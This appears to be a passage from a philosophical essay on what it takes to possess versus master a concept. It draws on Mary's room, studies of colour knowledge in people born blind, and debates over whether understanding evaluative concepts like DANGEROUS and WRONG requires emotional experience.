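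The view is attractive for moral concepts because it could reconcile two convictions that seem to conflict. Many philosophers think that people can have moral thoughts without being moved by them or seeing any reason to act on them. Many also think that mastering a moral term requires some connection between judgement and motivation. Greenberg suggests that both are right, because the first is about having the concept and the second is about mastering it. But this only helps if we can explain mastery without simply defining it as whatever the unmoved person lacks.

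### Three accounts of mastery

George Bealer distinguishes possessing a concept nominally from possessing it determinately. Nominal possession requires only the ability to think with the concept, even if the person defers to others or partly misunderstands it. Determinate possession is free of any such defect. Bealer's test for determinate possession is whether the person's intuitions about the concept would be correct if their intelligence, memory, attention and so on were good enough.

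Bealer imagines a woman who begins using a new word, "multigon", in her diary. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other closed figures with straight sides, but has never considered whether it applies to triangles. Her concept might cover all such figures or only those with at least five sides. When she does consider the question, if she possesses the concept determinately and is thinking clearly, it will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if the concept covers triangles, and that it can't if it doesn't. Burge's patient fails the equivalent test because it seems to him that arthritis can occur in a thigh, and thinking harder wouldn't help.

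Bealer's test suits concepts whose application people can work out by reflection. It is harder to use with WRONG, because people who seem to understand the concept equally well, and to be equally clever and careful, still disagree about whether eating animals is wrong. We would have to say that some of them haven't mastered WRONG, or that they would agree under better conditions, and we have no way of checking either.

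In *Know-how and concept possession*, Bengson and Moffett (2007) describe reasonable mastery as a level between merely having a concept and mastering it fully. A five-year-old who believes that three times three is nine because someone told her has the concept MULTIPLICATION, but only just. A nine-year-old who has spent a year on multiplication tables has reasonable mastery of it, although most nine-year-olds are far from full mastery.

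Bengson and Moffett argue that reasonable mastery of some concepts requires an ability. They ask us to imagine an adult, Irina, who tries several times to add one and one and sincerely writes down 1, then 0, then 11. She isn't tired, drunk or nervous, and she does no better with other numbers. Irina might know from memory that seven and five make twelve, but she clearly lacks reasonable mastery of PLUS, because she can't use it to do even the simplest sums. They call such concepts ability-based, and their other examples include MINUS, AND and IF.

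The relevant ability is the ability to use the concept. Bengson and Moffett contrast addition with the quintuple salchow, a figure-skating jump with five rotations. A skater can know how to do the jump without being able to do it, because she lacks the athletic ability. Similarly, a paralysed man who can't move away from a fire may understand DANGEROUS perfectly. There would be more reason to doubt his understanding if he couldn't see that the fire gave him any reason to move.

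On a third approach, mastery is purely a matter of degree. Abath analyses having the concept of arthritis as knowing what arthritis is, which people can do in part. Knowledge that something is the case doesn't come in degrees in this way. It's fine to say that Alice knows in part what arthritis is, but it sounds odd to say that she knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. Burge's patient knows in part what arthritis is because most of his answers to the question "What is arthritis?" are true and one is false. Someone who gives only true answers knows more fully what it is.

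This fits ordinary speech and answers Bach without any mysterious notion of understanding a concept. But counting true and false answers isn't enough to measure understanding. Someone who knows only that arthritis makes joints hurt has made no mistakes, but doesn't understand ARTHRITIS better than an experienced rheumatologist who holds one mistaken theory. Some answers must matter more than others, so a theory of degrees has to specify which ones are central. Peacocke faced the same problem with inferences.

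### Mary in the black-and-white room

All three accounts give sensible results for arithmetic and arthritis, but they are harder to apply where mastery might require an experience. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television, but she has never seen colour. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave out some facts about experience, though he later changed his mind.

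Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. They say she acquires a phenomenal concept, which a person can have only after having the experience it refers to. She then uses this concept to think about something she already knew under a scientific description.

Derek Ball and Michael Tye use Burge's argument to deny that there are any such concepts. Before her release, Mary can talk to people outside the room, believe that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green, and wonder what it is like to see red. She would easily satisfy conditions like Peacocke's. If the patient has ARTHRITIS, then Mary already has the concept of seeing red, as well as RED itself. After she has seen some tomatoes and limes, she may say that her earlier beliefs about red, orange and green were right. This is natural if she is thinking about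 the experience with the same concept as before, and slightly puzzling if she isn't.

Mary, then, may possess the relevant concept in the room without having mastered it. Gabriel Rabin argues against Jackson that if Mary fails to work out what seeing red is like only because she hasn't mastered a concept, her failure doesn't reveal a non-physical fact, just as the five-year-old's failure at multiplication doesn't reveal anything strange about numbers. Torin Alter replies to Ball and Tye that both Jackson's argument and the physicalist reply can be restated in terms of mastery. If Mary can't master the concept despite reasoning perfectly and having all the physical information, Jackson can ask why, and physicalists can answer that mastering it requires having had the experience. So it may not matter much to the debate about physicalism whether Mary lacks the concept or lacks mastery of it.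 The distinction matters more with WRONG, because a person can believe that something is wrong only if they have that concept.

Accounts of mastery differ on whether Mary has mastered RED before her release. On Peacocke's account she hasn't, because if we showed her an unlabelled red card, she wouldn't be disposed to judge that it was red. On Bengson and Moffett's, the answer depends on whether simple uses of RED include telling red things by looking. She lacks reasonable mastery if they do, but otherwise she uses the concept better than we do. She can find out that a tomato is red by measuring the light it reflects, much as a blind speaker imagined by Michael Smith detects colours without seeing them, and she can also infer that it isn't green.

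Bealer's improvements wouldn't give Mary any new experiences, but she may not need any, since she can already answer any question about what sorts of things could be red. On Abath's account, she knows what red is more fully than any ordinary person does, apart from one answer she can give only after her release, when she can point at the tomato and say that red is *that*. The account doesn't determine how much that answer counts compared with everything else she knows.

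### Colour knowledge in people born blind

No one has Mary's knowledge of physics, but many people have never seen colours. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied what people blind from birth know about colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 congenitally blind adults and two sighted groups of 20 and 35. In one task, the blind participants and the sighted participants in the laboratory sorted 30 cards with animal names, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers recorded which pairs of animals each person put in the same pile and measured how closely these patterns agreed, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

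| Animals sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The blind participants did well on shape and texture and badly on colour. Sighted people grouped the polar bear, sheep and swan as white, and the pig and flamingo as pink. The blind participants formed no such groups.

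Kim and colleagues also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that is higher when people choose the same words. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Blind people did worst on colour even though it is the easiest to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. They seem instead to infer what animals look like from what kind of animal they are. This works for shape and texture, since birds generally have wings and feathers, but not for colours such as the white of polar bears.

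Sorting animals by colour tests both colour concepts and knowledge of animals, so this result doesn't show that blind people have colour concepts without mastering them. Someone who doesn't know that flamingos are pink is ignorant about flamingos, and a sighted person who had never seen or heard of one wouldn't know their colour either.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked questions that depend less on remembering particular facts. They had 20 blind and 19 sighted adults rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects picked at random from the same category were to have the same colour. The objects were natural things (such as lemons), artefacts whose colour matters to their function (such as stop signs), and artefacts whose colour doesn't (such as cars). Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably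 match and that two cars probably wouldn't. With familiar objects, the blind participants distinguished natural things from artefacts like cars somewhat less sharply than the sighted participants did. With invented objects, whose colours nobody could have memorised, the groups did not differ reliably in how they distinguished the categories. But when participants named the colours of familiar objects, the blind group agreed with one another much less than the sighted group did.

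Hauptman, Keil and colleagues found something similar in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various artefacts were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy tale book than to an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and colours catch a child's attention. The estimates of individual blind people correlated with the average of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4 correlated with those of each group at about 0.5, which suggests that a good deal of this information is available in language.

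Blind people can therefore explain why things have the colours they do and make predictions about objects they have never heard of, which takes more than repeating other people's sentences. Kim, Elli and Bedny also cite earlier work in which blind adults judged red to be more like orange than like blue, and young blind children knew that only the eyes can perceive colour. On any account that measures mastery by inference and explanation, these people have a good grasp of RED. Someone who thinks they still haven't mastered it must mean that mastery requires recognising red by sight or knowing what it looks like. None of these experiments tests that claim, since nobody doubts that people blind from birth can do neither.

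### One concept or two

Mary also differs from the patient with arthritis, who understands ARTHRITIS better once the doctor corrects his false belief. She has no false beliefs about red to correct. This suggests a rival reading, on which nothing was wrong with her old concept and she acquires a second one when she leaves the room.

Mary's old concept of seeing red is third-personal. It picks out the experience as the one people with normal vision have when they look at ripe tomatoes. Her new concept is first-personal, and it picks out the same experience by what it is like to have it. David Chalmers draws a distinction like this. In Katalin Balog's theory, a thought that uses the first-personal concept partly consists of the experience itself, or of an imagined version of it, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. If that is right, it helps explain why Mary couldn't get the concept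 from a book.

Ball and Tye's argument applies to this new concept too. Suppose that after her release Mary coins the word "zed" for what seeing red is like, and uses it in a letter to her sister, who is still in the room. The sister can wonder whether zed is pleasant. By Burge's reasoning, she has borrowed Mary's first-personal concept without having seen red. Defenders of the two-concept reading can follow Recanati and answer that the sister has a deferential concept that picks out the same experience in another way. The dispute is then about whether people who think about the same thing in different ways are using different concepts, or one concept that they understand differently.

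Martine Nida-Rümelin's case of Marianna seems to favour two concepts. Marianna, like Mary, has grown up without seeing colours. Before she goes outside, she spends time in a room with coloured patches on the walls and no way to tell which colour is which. When she looks at a red patch, she learns what it is like to see red. But she doesn't know that people have this experience when they look at tomatoes, and she may guess that they have it when they look at the sky. She can't connect her new knowledge to her old beliefs about seeing red until somebody tells her which patch is red. If she had only come to understand her old concept better, she shouldn't have needed to be told.

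Philosophers influenced by Gottlob Frege have a general argument for the same conclusion. If a rational person can believe one thing while doubting another, the two thoughts must be different. Marianna believes that seeing red is seeing red but doubts that seeing red is *this*, so on this argument she must be using two concepts. But Rattan points out that incomplete understanding seems to provide counterexamples. Suppose that being a valid argument just is being an argument whose conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A student who hasn't fully understood VALID might rationally doubt this without doubting that an argument is valid if and only if it is valid. If Rattan's supposition is right, the student has believed and doubted the same thought. Anyone who accepts such cases can say that Marianna, too, has a single concept that she doesn't fully understand.

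It may be more useful to look at what happens to a person's old judgements. When Burge's patient comes to understand ARTHRITIS better, he stops applying it to his thigh. When the nine-year-old masters MULTIPLICATION, she can do sums she couldn't do before. Mary's release changes none of her beliefs about which things are red or why, although she can now recognise red things by looking. This supports the two-concept reading only weakly, because Jackson stipulated that she already knew all the physical facts, which left little room for her beliefs to improve.

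No such stipulation applies to evaluative concepts, so the comparison could be more informative for them. Suppose someone has always classified acts as wrong without feeling anything about them, and begins to feel guilt in middle age. If he now notices wrongs he used to miss, or sees new reasons against an act, he probably understands WRONG better. If he still classifies acts exactly as before, for the same reasons, and has only learned what it is like to feel guilty about them, it would be more natural to say that he has gained a second concept and that he understood the first one all along.

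## Whether mastering an evaluative concept requires emotion

Many philosophers would say that the man who begins to feel guilt in middle age understands WRONG better than he used to, even if he classifies acts exactly as before. They think calling an act wrong is partly saying how people should feel about it, so someone who has never had the feeling doesn't fully know what he is saying. The usual way to make this precise is neo-sentimentalism, a position in ethics that Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named.

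### Danger and appropriate fear

Neo-sentimentalists pair each evaluative concept with an emotion. As Blaiklock states the view, a thing falls under the concept if and only if it is appropriate to feel that emotion towards it. For example, a stove is dangerous if and only if it is appropriate to fear it, and an act is shameful if and only if it is appropriate to be ashamed of it.

The word "appropriate" allows for mistakes. A child may be terrified of a friendly dog, but the dog isn't dangerous, because fear of it is inappropriate. A tired electrician may feel nothing about a live cable, even though it is dangerous. Such cases are harder to explain on other views that base morality on emotion. Milona, in a review of *Ethical Sentimentalism*, contrasts neo-sentimentalism with Jesse Prinz's view that emotions constitute moral judgements. On Prinz's view, a magistrate who has heard so many burglary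 cases that she feels nothing about the latest one may not be judging that it is wrong, unless a tendency to feel something is enough.

"Appropriate" has to mean that the emotion fits its object, not that the emotion would be useful or polite. A racist joke may be funny even if nobody ought to laugh at it. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, imagines a demon who threatens to destroy the world unless people admire her. The threat gives people an excellent reason to admire her, but it doesn't make her admirable.

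Fear of a thing is presumably appropriate when the thing is likely to do harm. But then the biconditional is close to circular: the stove is dangerous because fear of it is appropriate, and fear of it is appropriate because it is dangerous. Neo-sentimentalists can accept this if they are only describing how two concepts are connected, but nobody could learn what danger is from the biconditional alone.

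A biconditional can also be true even if someone can understand one side without understanding the other. Perhaps every vertebrate with a heart has a kidney, but a child can understand HEART without having heard of kidneys. Blaiklock therefore adds that part of understanding that an act is shameful is understanding that shame about it is appropriate.

This may not be true of danger. Christine Tappolet, whom Blaiklock discusses, treats danger as a relation that doesn't depend on anyone's response. One thing is dangerous to another if it is likely to damage the other. In this sense, bleach is dangerous to bacteria whether or not anyone fears it. The concept that goes with fear would then be FEARSOME rather than DANGER. Blaiklock still uses DANGER because, in Blaiklock's view, the difference mostly doesn't matter.

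WRONG has the opposite problem, because too many emotions go with it. Guilt seems appropriate if the act was one's own, and indignation if it was somebody else's. In Blaiklock's example, a person is angry to find that a housemate has left their favourite mug half full of mouldy porridge. Their anger could present the deed as enraging, rude, inconsiderate or simply very bad. If emotions and evaluative concepts don't match one to one, it is hard to say which emotion somebody would have to feel to understand a given concept.

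### Emotion as a condition of possession

*Emotional experientialism* is Blaiklock's name for the view that understanding evaluative concepts requires emotional experience. On the strong version, a person without the relevant emotional experience does not understand the concept at all, and may not even possess it. On the weak version, such a person can possess and use the concept but lacks a certain kind of understanding of it.

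Linda Zagzebski is one of the philosophers Blaiklock associates with the strong version. In her account, people begin by judging things pitiful only while they are feeling pity, and later learn to make the same judgement without the feeling. Blaiklock objects that a thing is pitiful only if pity for it is appropriate, so somebody who judges it pitiful must already have some idea that pity can be misplaced. In Zagzebski's account, people acquire that idea later. Without it, a beginner who says "that's pitiful" may just be expressing pity rather than making a judgement.

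In *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, Oliver-Skuse (2020) makes a more careful proposal, using Peacocke's possession conditions. To have certain evaluative concepts, a thinker must be rationally compelled to form particular evaluative beliefs in response to particular emotions. If DANGEROUS is one of these concepts, a person has it only if her fear of the ice rationally compels her to believe that the ice is dangerous. Oliver-Skuse prefers this account to the view that some evaluative concepts simply are concepts of emotional responses, so that DANGEROUS would be the same concept as MERITING FEAR. Neo-sentimentalism seems to lead to that view, which Oliver-Skuse thinks is unstable.

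This resembles Peacocke's condition for RED, with fear in place of visual experience. It has the advantage of keeping DANGEROUS and FEAR distinct, since a person could form the belief without thinking about her own fear. But the compulsion should not be absolute, because a man who is terrified of flying and knows the accident statistics may believe that the plane is safe without losing the concept DANGEROUS.

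The proposal also seems not to require that a thinker has ever felt the relevant emotion, since it concerns how she would respond if she did. It may already be true of a woman who has never been afraid that, if she were afraid, she would believe she was in danger. She would then have the concept before ever feeling fear. A creature that couldn't feel fear under any circumstances is a harder case. Perhaps it fails the condition, or perhaps we can't sensibly ask how it would respond to a feeling it can't have.

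When the creature looks at a thin sheet of ice and says "that's dangerous", it can be right, argue with a skater who disagrees, and change its mind when somebody measures the thickness. If it lacked the concept DANGEROUS, it wouldn't be thinking that the ice is dangerous when it says this. But the reasons for crediting Burge's patient with ARTHRITIS apply to the creature too, and it knows far more about danger than the patient knows about arthritis. So the strong version is too demanding, at least for DANGEROUS. It is more plausible for a concept like DISGUSTING, where there is less to know apart from the response.

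### Irene on the ice

The best-known example on the weak side is Peter Goldie's Irene, a scientist who studies ice. Her upbringing was so sheltered that she has never felt fear, but she knows all about the dangers of walking on ice, and she knows that people in danger are typically afraid and try to get away. One day, out on the ice, she feels afraid for the first time. Goldie grants that she already knew the ice was dangerous, because she knew that it merited fear. But he claims that her first fear changes her understanding of the danger itself, and he compares the change to suddenly seeing a face in the moon.

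Blaiklock points out that Goldie conflates two comparisons. The first is between thinking about danger while afraid and thinking about it calmly. If that difference affected what Irene understood, her understanding of danger would change every time she stepped on or off the ice. The second is between Irene before she first felt fear and Irene at any time afterwards. Only the second comparison is relevant to mastery.

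Fear might give Irene a new way of spotting danger, by drawing her attention to a creak or a slight movement underfoot before she had worked out what it meant. But people are often afraid of harmless things and calm about deadly ones, so she would still have to rely on her science. Blaiklock contrasts her with Mary, the colour scientist, who will seldom need her instruments once she can see colours. Irene's new ability is useful, but it doesn't change what she already understood about danger.

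She also learns what fear feels like. When she thinks that the ice merits fear, she now knows which feeling it merits. Blaiklock accepts that this improves her understanding but denies that it transforms it. If fear had felt the way shame does, Irene would have discovered that instead, and the rest of her understanding of danger would have been the same.

This is a good objection, and it suggests that what Irene learns is mainly about fear. Whether that matters to her mastery of DANGEROUS depends on how central the experience is to the concept, and experience is much more central to some concepts than to others. Blaiklock imagines Harriet, a materials scientist who has read everything about gold and then sees some for the first time. She learns what gold looks like, but her grasp of GOLD was already excellent. Nobody has seen copernicium, an artificial element that scientists have made only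 in tiny, short-lived quantities, and chemists don't understand COPERNICIUM any worse for that. Blaiklock thinks that emotion matters more to evaluative concepts than the look of gold matters to GOLD, but less than the look of red matters to RED.

### The argument from valuing

Deonna and Teroni imagine an emotionless creature who has learned our evaluative words by observing how people respond to things, and who now applies them correctly on her own. She can call a lion terrifying, for example, even when nobody else is there to react to it. Deonna and Teroni grant that she understands something. But calling an act shameful is closely tied to seeing a reason to reject it, and they wonder what a reason could be to someone who has never felt an emotion.

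Neither this example nor Montague's, of the android Data who knows what is valuable but not what value is, proves much by itself, since a reader who doesn't share the intuition can simply disagree. Blaiklock, however, develops Deonna and Teroni's remarks into an argument. For DANGEROUS, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has mastered DANGEROUS understands that fear of dangerous things is appropriate, and also why it is appropriate.
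2. Understanding why it is appropriate requires knowing what it is like to value something.
3. Knowing what it is like to value something requires having had some emotional experience.
4. So mastering DANGEROUS requires having had some emotional experience.

The notion of valuing comes from Samuel Scheffler, who distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. Scheffler believes that folk dancing, bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history are valuable, but he doesn't value them himself. On his account, valuing something involves believing it is good, being susceptible to various emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. A bird-watcher is excited at the prospect of seeing a rare bird and disappointed to have just missed it, but Scheffler feels neither emotion.

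On this view, a person who values her hands knows what it is like for something to matter to her, so fear of a stove that could injure her hands makes sense to her. The emotionless creature knows that fear is the right response, but only as someone might know a rule of etiquette, such as how to address a bishop.

One doubt about the first premise is that if danger is just the likelihood of damage, a person could understand it completely without thinking about fear. Kauppinen concedes that someone used to managing a threat may recognise that it is dangerous without being afraid, and suggests that fear fits the fearsome instead, meaning what a person really can't manage. One could also doubt that mastery includes knowing *why* fear is appropriate, since a nine-year-old can have a good grasp of MULTIPLICATION without knowing why the order of the numbers makes no difference. But mastery does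 seem to require some understanding of why, because a person who knew only that fear was appropriate would be relying on a list of cases and wouldn't know how to classify a new one.

The second premise is more doubtful, because Irene can explain why fear is appropriate. Fear makes people keep away from things, dangerous things injure those who don't keep away, and injuries hurt, disable and kill. Blaiklock notes that on some accounts this would be enough. The emotionless creature could give the same explanation. If we asked her what is bad about being disabled, she could say that disabled people may be unable to do things they care about.

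Blaiklock would say that this understanding is still theoretical. The creature understands that fear is appropriate, but its appropriateness isn't fully intelligible to her, because she doesn't know what it is like for anything to matter. But "understanding why" now seems to have changed meaning. If it means being able to explain why fear is appropriate and to apply the explanation to new cases, the first premise is plausible but the second looks false. If it means having a sense, from one's own experience, of what makes fear reasonable, the second premise is plausible, but there is no clear reason to think that mastering DANGEROUS requires it. As Blaiklock recognises, Scheffler's own account supports this worry, since he thinks the bird-watcher differs from him in emotional dispositions, not in seeing a value that he misses.

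A defender could connect the two kinds of understanding by showing that somebody without the experience also makes mistakes in applying evaluative concepts. Perhaps the creature can't work out whether a person should fear losing a finger more than losing all their family photographs, because she has never cared about either. That would be a failure of understanding, but Deonna and Teroni stipulate that she applies evaluative concepts correctly, so their example can't provide evidence of it. We would need to know how people with real emotional deficits judge unfamiliar cases.

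The third premise is more secure if valuing involves emotions by definition. But Blaiklock doesn't count bodily sensations and moods as emotional experiences, since philosophers commonly hold that they aren't about anything. A creature that could suffer pain and enjoy warmth, but had no emotions, would still know what it is like for things to go badly for her. This might be enough to make sense of avoiding the stove, though probably not of being ashamed. For DANGEROUS, the premise may establish only that a person needs some affect, meaning pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

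Blaiklock also doubts that a creature with no emotions could have learned all this, since it would have no curiosity and might just sit there. If so, people need emotion to acquire evaluative concepts, but it doesn't follow that emotion is part of understanding them. People also need oxygen to learn arithmetic, but oxygen isn't part of understanding arithmetic. Similarly, Blaiklock allows that a society without shame might never have come up with the concept SHAMEFUL, but finds it plausible that an individual who had never felt shame could pick up the concept from others.

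### What imagination can replace

The examples from Goldie and from Deonna and Teroni support claims of different scope. *Specific* emotional experientialism holds that fully understanding a particular evaluative concept requires having felt a particular emotion, such as fear for DANGEROUS or grief for GRIEVOUS. *General* emotional experientialism holds only that someone who has never had any emotions cannot fully understand evaluative concepts. Blaiklock rejects the specific claim and defends the general one.

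Imagination can sometimes make up for a missing emotion. Someone who has never grieved can form some idea of what losing her sister would be like, because she loves her sister, misses her when she is away and has worried about her when she was ill, and she can combine these experiences. Blaiklock calls this dramatic imagination, because it involves taking up a perspective that isn't one's own. A creature that had never felt anything would have no experiences to combine.

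This seems right about grief, and it casts doubt on what Goldie says about Irene. Even a very sheltered woman has presumably been disappointed, startled and anxious about her work. She could probably have imagined much of what it is like to fear for her life before she stepped onto the ice.

But the general claim doesn't specify how much emotional experience is enough. Blaiklock says that imagination works "at least sometimes", but it might not work for everyone. Suppose a man has been bored, irritated and pleased with himself, but has never felt guilt or pity. Unlike the creature, he has a fairly active emotional life. He may still be unable to imagine anything like guilt from the emotions he has had, just as someone who had seen only shades of yellow might struggle to imagine blue. If he can't, he would lack the fuller understanding of WRONG that Blaiklock describes.

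### Whether fear comes before or after the judgement

So far the argument has assumed that emotions could help us understand values. Supporters of the reactive theory, including Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin, hold instead that an emotion is a response to a value that the person has already recognised, or seems to have recognised. On this view, a person at the zoo who sees a tiger leap at her first represents it as dangerous, without emotion, and then fears it for that reason. Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, infer that if the theory is right, somebody who had never felt fear could be just as good at recognising danger, since recognition comes before fear.

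The theory doesn't necessarily make affect irrelevant, because its supporters disagree about what the earlier recognition is. Mulligan thinks that people *feel* values before they have emotions about them. Critics object that these feelings are either emotions themselves or something mysterious. Müller thinks that people recognize values by seeing a situation in light of their concerns, but Robert Roberts holds that seeing a situation this way is itself an emotion. Massin allows many sorts of recognition, including ordinary beliefs. Only something like these beliefs would clearly be available to the emotionless creature.

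Müller and Massin support the theory with observations about how people talk. It sounds odd to say that you are afraid of a dog because it has big sharp teeth, but that the teeth don't make it dangerous in the least. They take this to show that mentioning the teeth implied that the dog was dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet instead explain the oddness by saying that it is hard to make sense of someone who fears a thing while believing that it is not dangerous. It doesn't follow that the person must have believed it was dangerous, because she may not have considered the matter.

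Díaz and Tappolet also searched a collection of more than a billion words of American English to see how often people explain their fear by mentioning danger. Of 175 passages containing "afraid because", three went on to mention danger, threat, risk, harm or a related word. Of 630 passages that used "because" to explain why someone was afraid *of* something, twelve did, and they mark five of those as arguably irrelevant.

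They then surveyed 51 people, asking each how far they agreed with two of three statements and why. Each statement gave a plain fact as a reason for fear. If people accept such facts as reasons only because they assume there is danger, many should have mentioned danger when explaining why they agreed.

| Reason to be afraid | Agreed | Mentioned danger, threat, risk or harm when explaining |
|---|---|---|
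| An animal has big sharp teeth and is approaching fast | 31 of 33 | 8 of 31 |
| Unhygienic street food can cause food poisoning | 28 of 37 | 5 of 28 |
| A cliff edge is high and slippery | 28 of 32 | 12 of 28 |
| Total | 87 of 102 | 25 of 87 |

Most people who agreed used words like "attack", "sick" and "fall" instead. Díaz and Tappolet conclude that fear makes perfect sense as a response to non-evaluative facts.

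These numbers show that people don't usually *say* that they are afraid because of danger. They are weaker evidence about what people think. Somebody who fears an animal because it might attack has arguably already recognised the danger, whether or not she uses the word. Díaz and Tappolet answer that if every description like this counts as implicitly evaluative, no linguistic evidence could refute the theory. This is a fair objection to defenders who rely on linguistic evidence, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. They add that the danger can't have been too obvious to mention, because some participants did mention it. But people differ in how willing they are to state the obvious.

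The dispute also concerns knowledge more directly than understanding. A walker may have understood DANGEROUS perfectly since childhood, even if fear is what first alerts her to a crumbling cliff edge. If she instead judges the edge dangerous before she feels afraid, her understanding of danger may still come from earlier frights. The reactive theory is a serious problem for emotional experientialism only if recognizing danger before feeling fear involves a full understanding of danger and no emotion, past or present.

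Díaz and Tappolet count a 2023 study by Díaz and Prinz, on evaluative judgement and alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own emotions), among the empirical evidence that emotion helps us recognise values. But people with alexithymia still have emotions, unlike the emotionless creature. Deonna and Teroni describe a father who feels guilty about his daughter's death but doesn't recognise the feeling as guilt, and Blaiklock counts this as emotional experience. If people who can't identify their feelings are worse at evaluative judgement, it may be because they can't use those feelings to tell which concept applies. That would make emotional awareness useful for applying evaluative concepts, but it wouldn't show whether someone without the emotions could master those concepts.

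### Knowing a value and grasping it

Kauppinen avoids much of this dispute by making emotion a source of understanding rather than of justified belief. His main example comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, an embittered and newly released convict, steals a coin from an orphan boy. In Kauppinen's telling, Valjean knows immediately that this is wrong and that he has no excuse, but he chooses to ignore it. That night he lies awake weeping with guilt and shame. Kauppinen thinks Valjean doesn't fully *grasp* that what he did was wrong until then.

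Kauppinen explains this with an account of what emotions are like. Suppose a zoo visitor sees that the gorilla's cage is open and becomes afraid. According to Kauppinen, her fear directs her to get away to protect herself. It also directs her to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a presumptively decisive reason to do so. A presumptively decisive reason is one to act on unless something weighty counts against it. If she accepts the second direction, she believes that the gorilla is dangerous. Her fear is fitting if the gorilla's features really do give her such a reason. Fear of an overfriendly poodle isn't fitting, because the poodle's features give no such reason.

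Kauppinen then argues that values are essentially things that call for a response. If something is disgusting, for instance, there is a reason to avoid contact with it. So an experience can make clear what a value is only if the experience is itself positive or negative and directs us to respond. Emotions and simpler feelings of attraction and aversion meet both conditions, and Kauppinen can't think of any other experiences that do. He doesn't require that the person be motivated to act. Someone who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may be angry and grasp how bad it was without being moved to do anything, because there is nothing left to do.

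The account explains why Jean's night of guilt seems so important, but another possible explanation is that Jean had been ignoring something he knew, and guilt made it impossible to go on ignoring it. Kauppinen himself says that feeling the wrongness of an act makes it harder to rationalise the act away. Guilt may have changed what Jean pays attention to without changing how well he understands WRONG.

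Kauppinen's argument also assumes that we can fully grasp only what we can grasp through experience. He applies this even to geometry. We can recognise a square by sight, but we can't distinguish a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, from a figure with slightly more or fewer, so he thinks our grasp of the chiliagon is poorer. Our grasp of it is certainly different, but a mathematician can define a chiliagon, calculate its angles and prove theorems about it, and it would be strange to say that she hasn't mastered CHILIAGON. If full grasp requires more than she has, it isn't the same as mastery, and a person could master WRONG without fully grasping it.

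Large numbers raise a similar difficulty. Kauppinen observes that people are often moved more by one suffering child than by many, and cites an experiment in which people were willing to give more to treat a single named child than a group of eight. He takes this as support for his view, because people do seem to have trouble grasping how much worse the deaths of many are. Yet most people can say that eight deaths are worse than one and explain why, even when their feelings suggest otherwise. They use their understanding of what is bad to correct their feelings, so this understanding can't consist only in what they feel.

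Kauppinen makes a prediction that could help decide the matter. He expects people who can't feel guilt to know that certain acts are wrong, but to have trouble seeing why some acts are ruled out regardless of what one wants, and therefore to misjudge novel situations. If they do misjudge them, and not just because they are impulsive or inattentive, that would be good evidence that guilt contributes to understanding WRONG. If they judge new cases as well as anyone else but still act wrongly, that would suggest instead that they understand wrongness and don't care about it.

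## Using evaluative words correctly without caring

A man can't decide whether to vote. Shortly before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. The man says he is glad to have that settled and is going home to bed. When the friend asks about voting, he replies that he knows he ought to but doesn't see why that gives him any motive. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich expects this answer to baffle us. Philosophers call the man an amoralist if he isn't tired or joking and moral judgements never motivate him.

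People who doubt that an amoralist understands WRONG tend to have one of two reasons. Some grant that he applies the concept correctly but say that mastery takes more than that. Others think he couldn't keep applying it correctly, because only people who share a moral outlook can see what wrong acts have in common. These reasons conflict, because if amoralists can't see what wrong acts have in common, then no amoralist applies WRONG correctly, and so none can be an example of correct use without mastery.

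### Brink's amoralist and Hare's inverted commas

The doubt about mastery usually comes from motivational internalism. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it, though the motivation can be weak and other desires can outweigh it. Externalists think the connection is common but not necessary. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes internalism from moral rationalism, the view that a moral obligation to do something entails a reason to do it. For example, someone could accept that they have a reason to vote and still feel no inclination to.

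Depression is a problem for internalists. Bromwich describes a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to feed the baby regularly. To allow for such people, Michael Smith claims only that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The version of internalism that the externalist Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues against, quoted in Skorupski (2001), also makes an exception for people with more general motivational disorders. Bromwich thinks these exceptions make internalism hard to distinguish from externalism. But a depressed person has lost interest in most things, whereas the amoralist whom David Brink used against internalism may be clear-headed, energetic and indifferent only to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes him as apparently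 rational and strong-willed. Smith still has to say that this man is irrational or isn't really making moral judgements.

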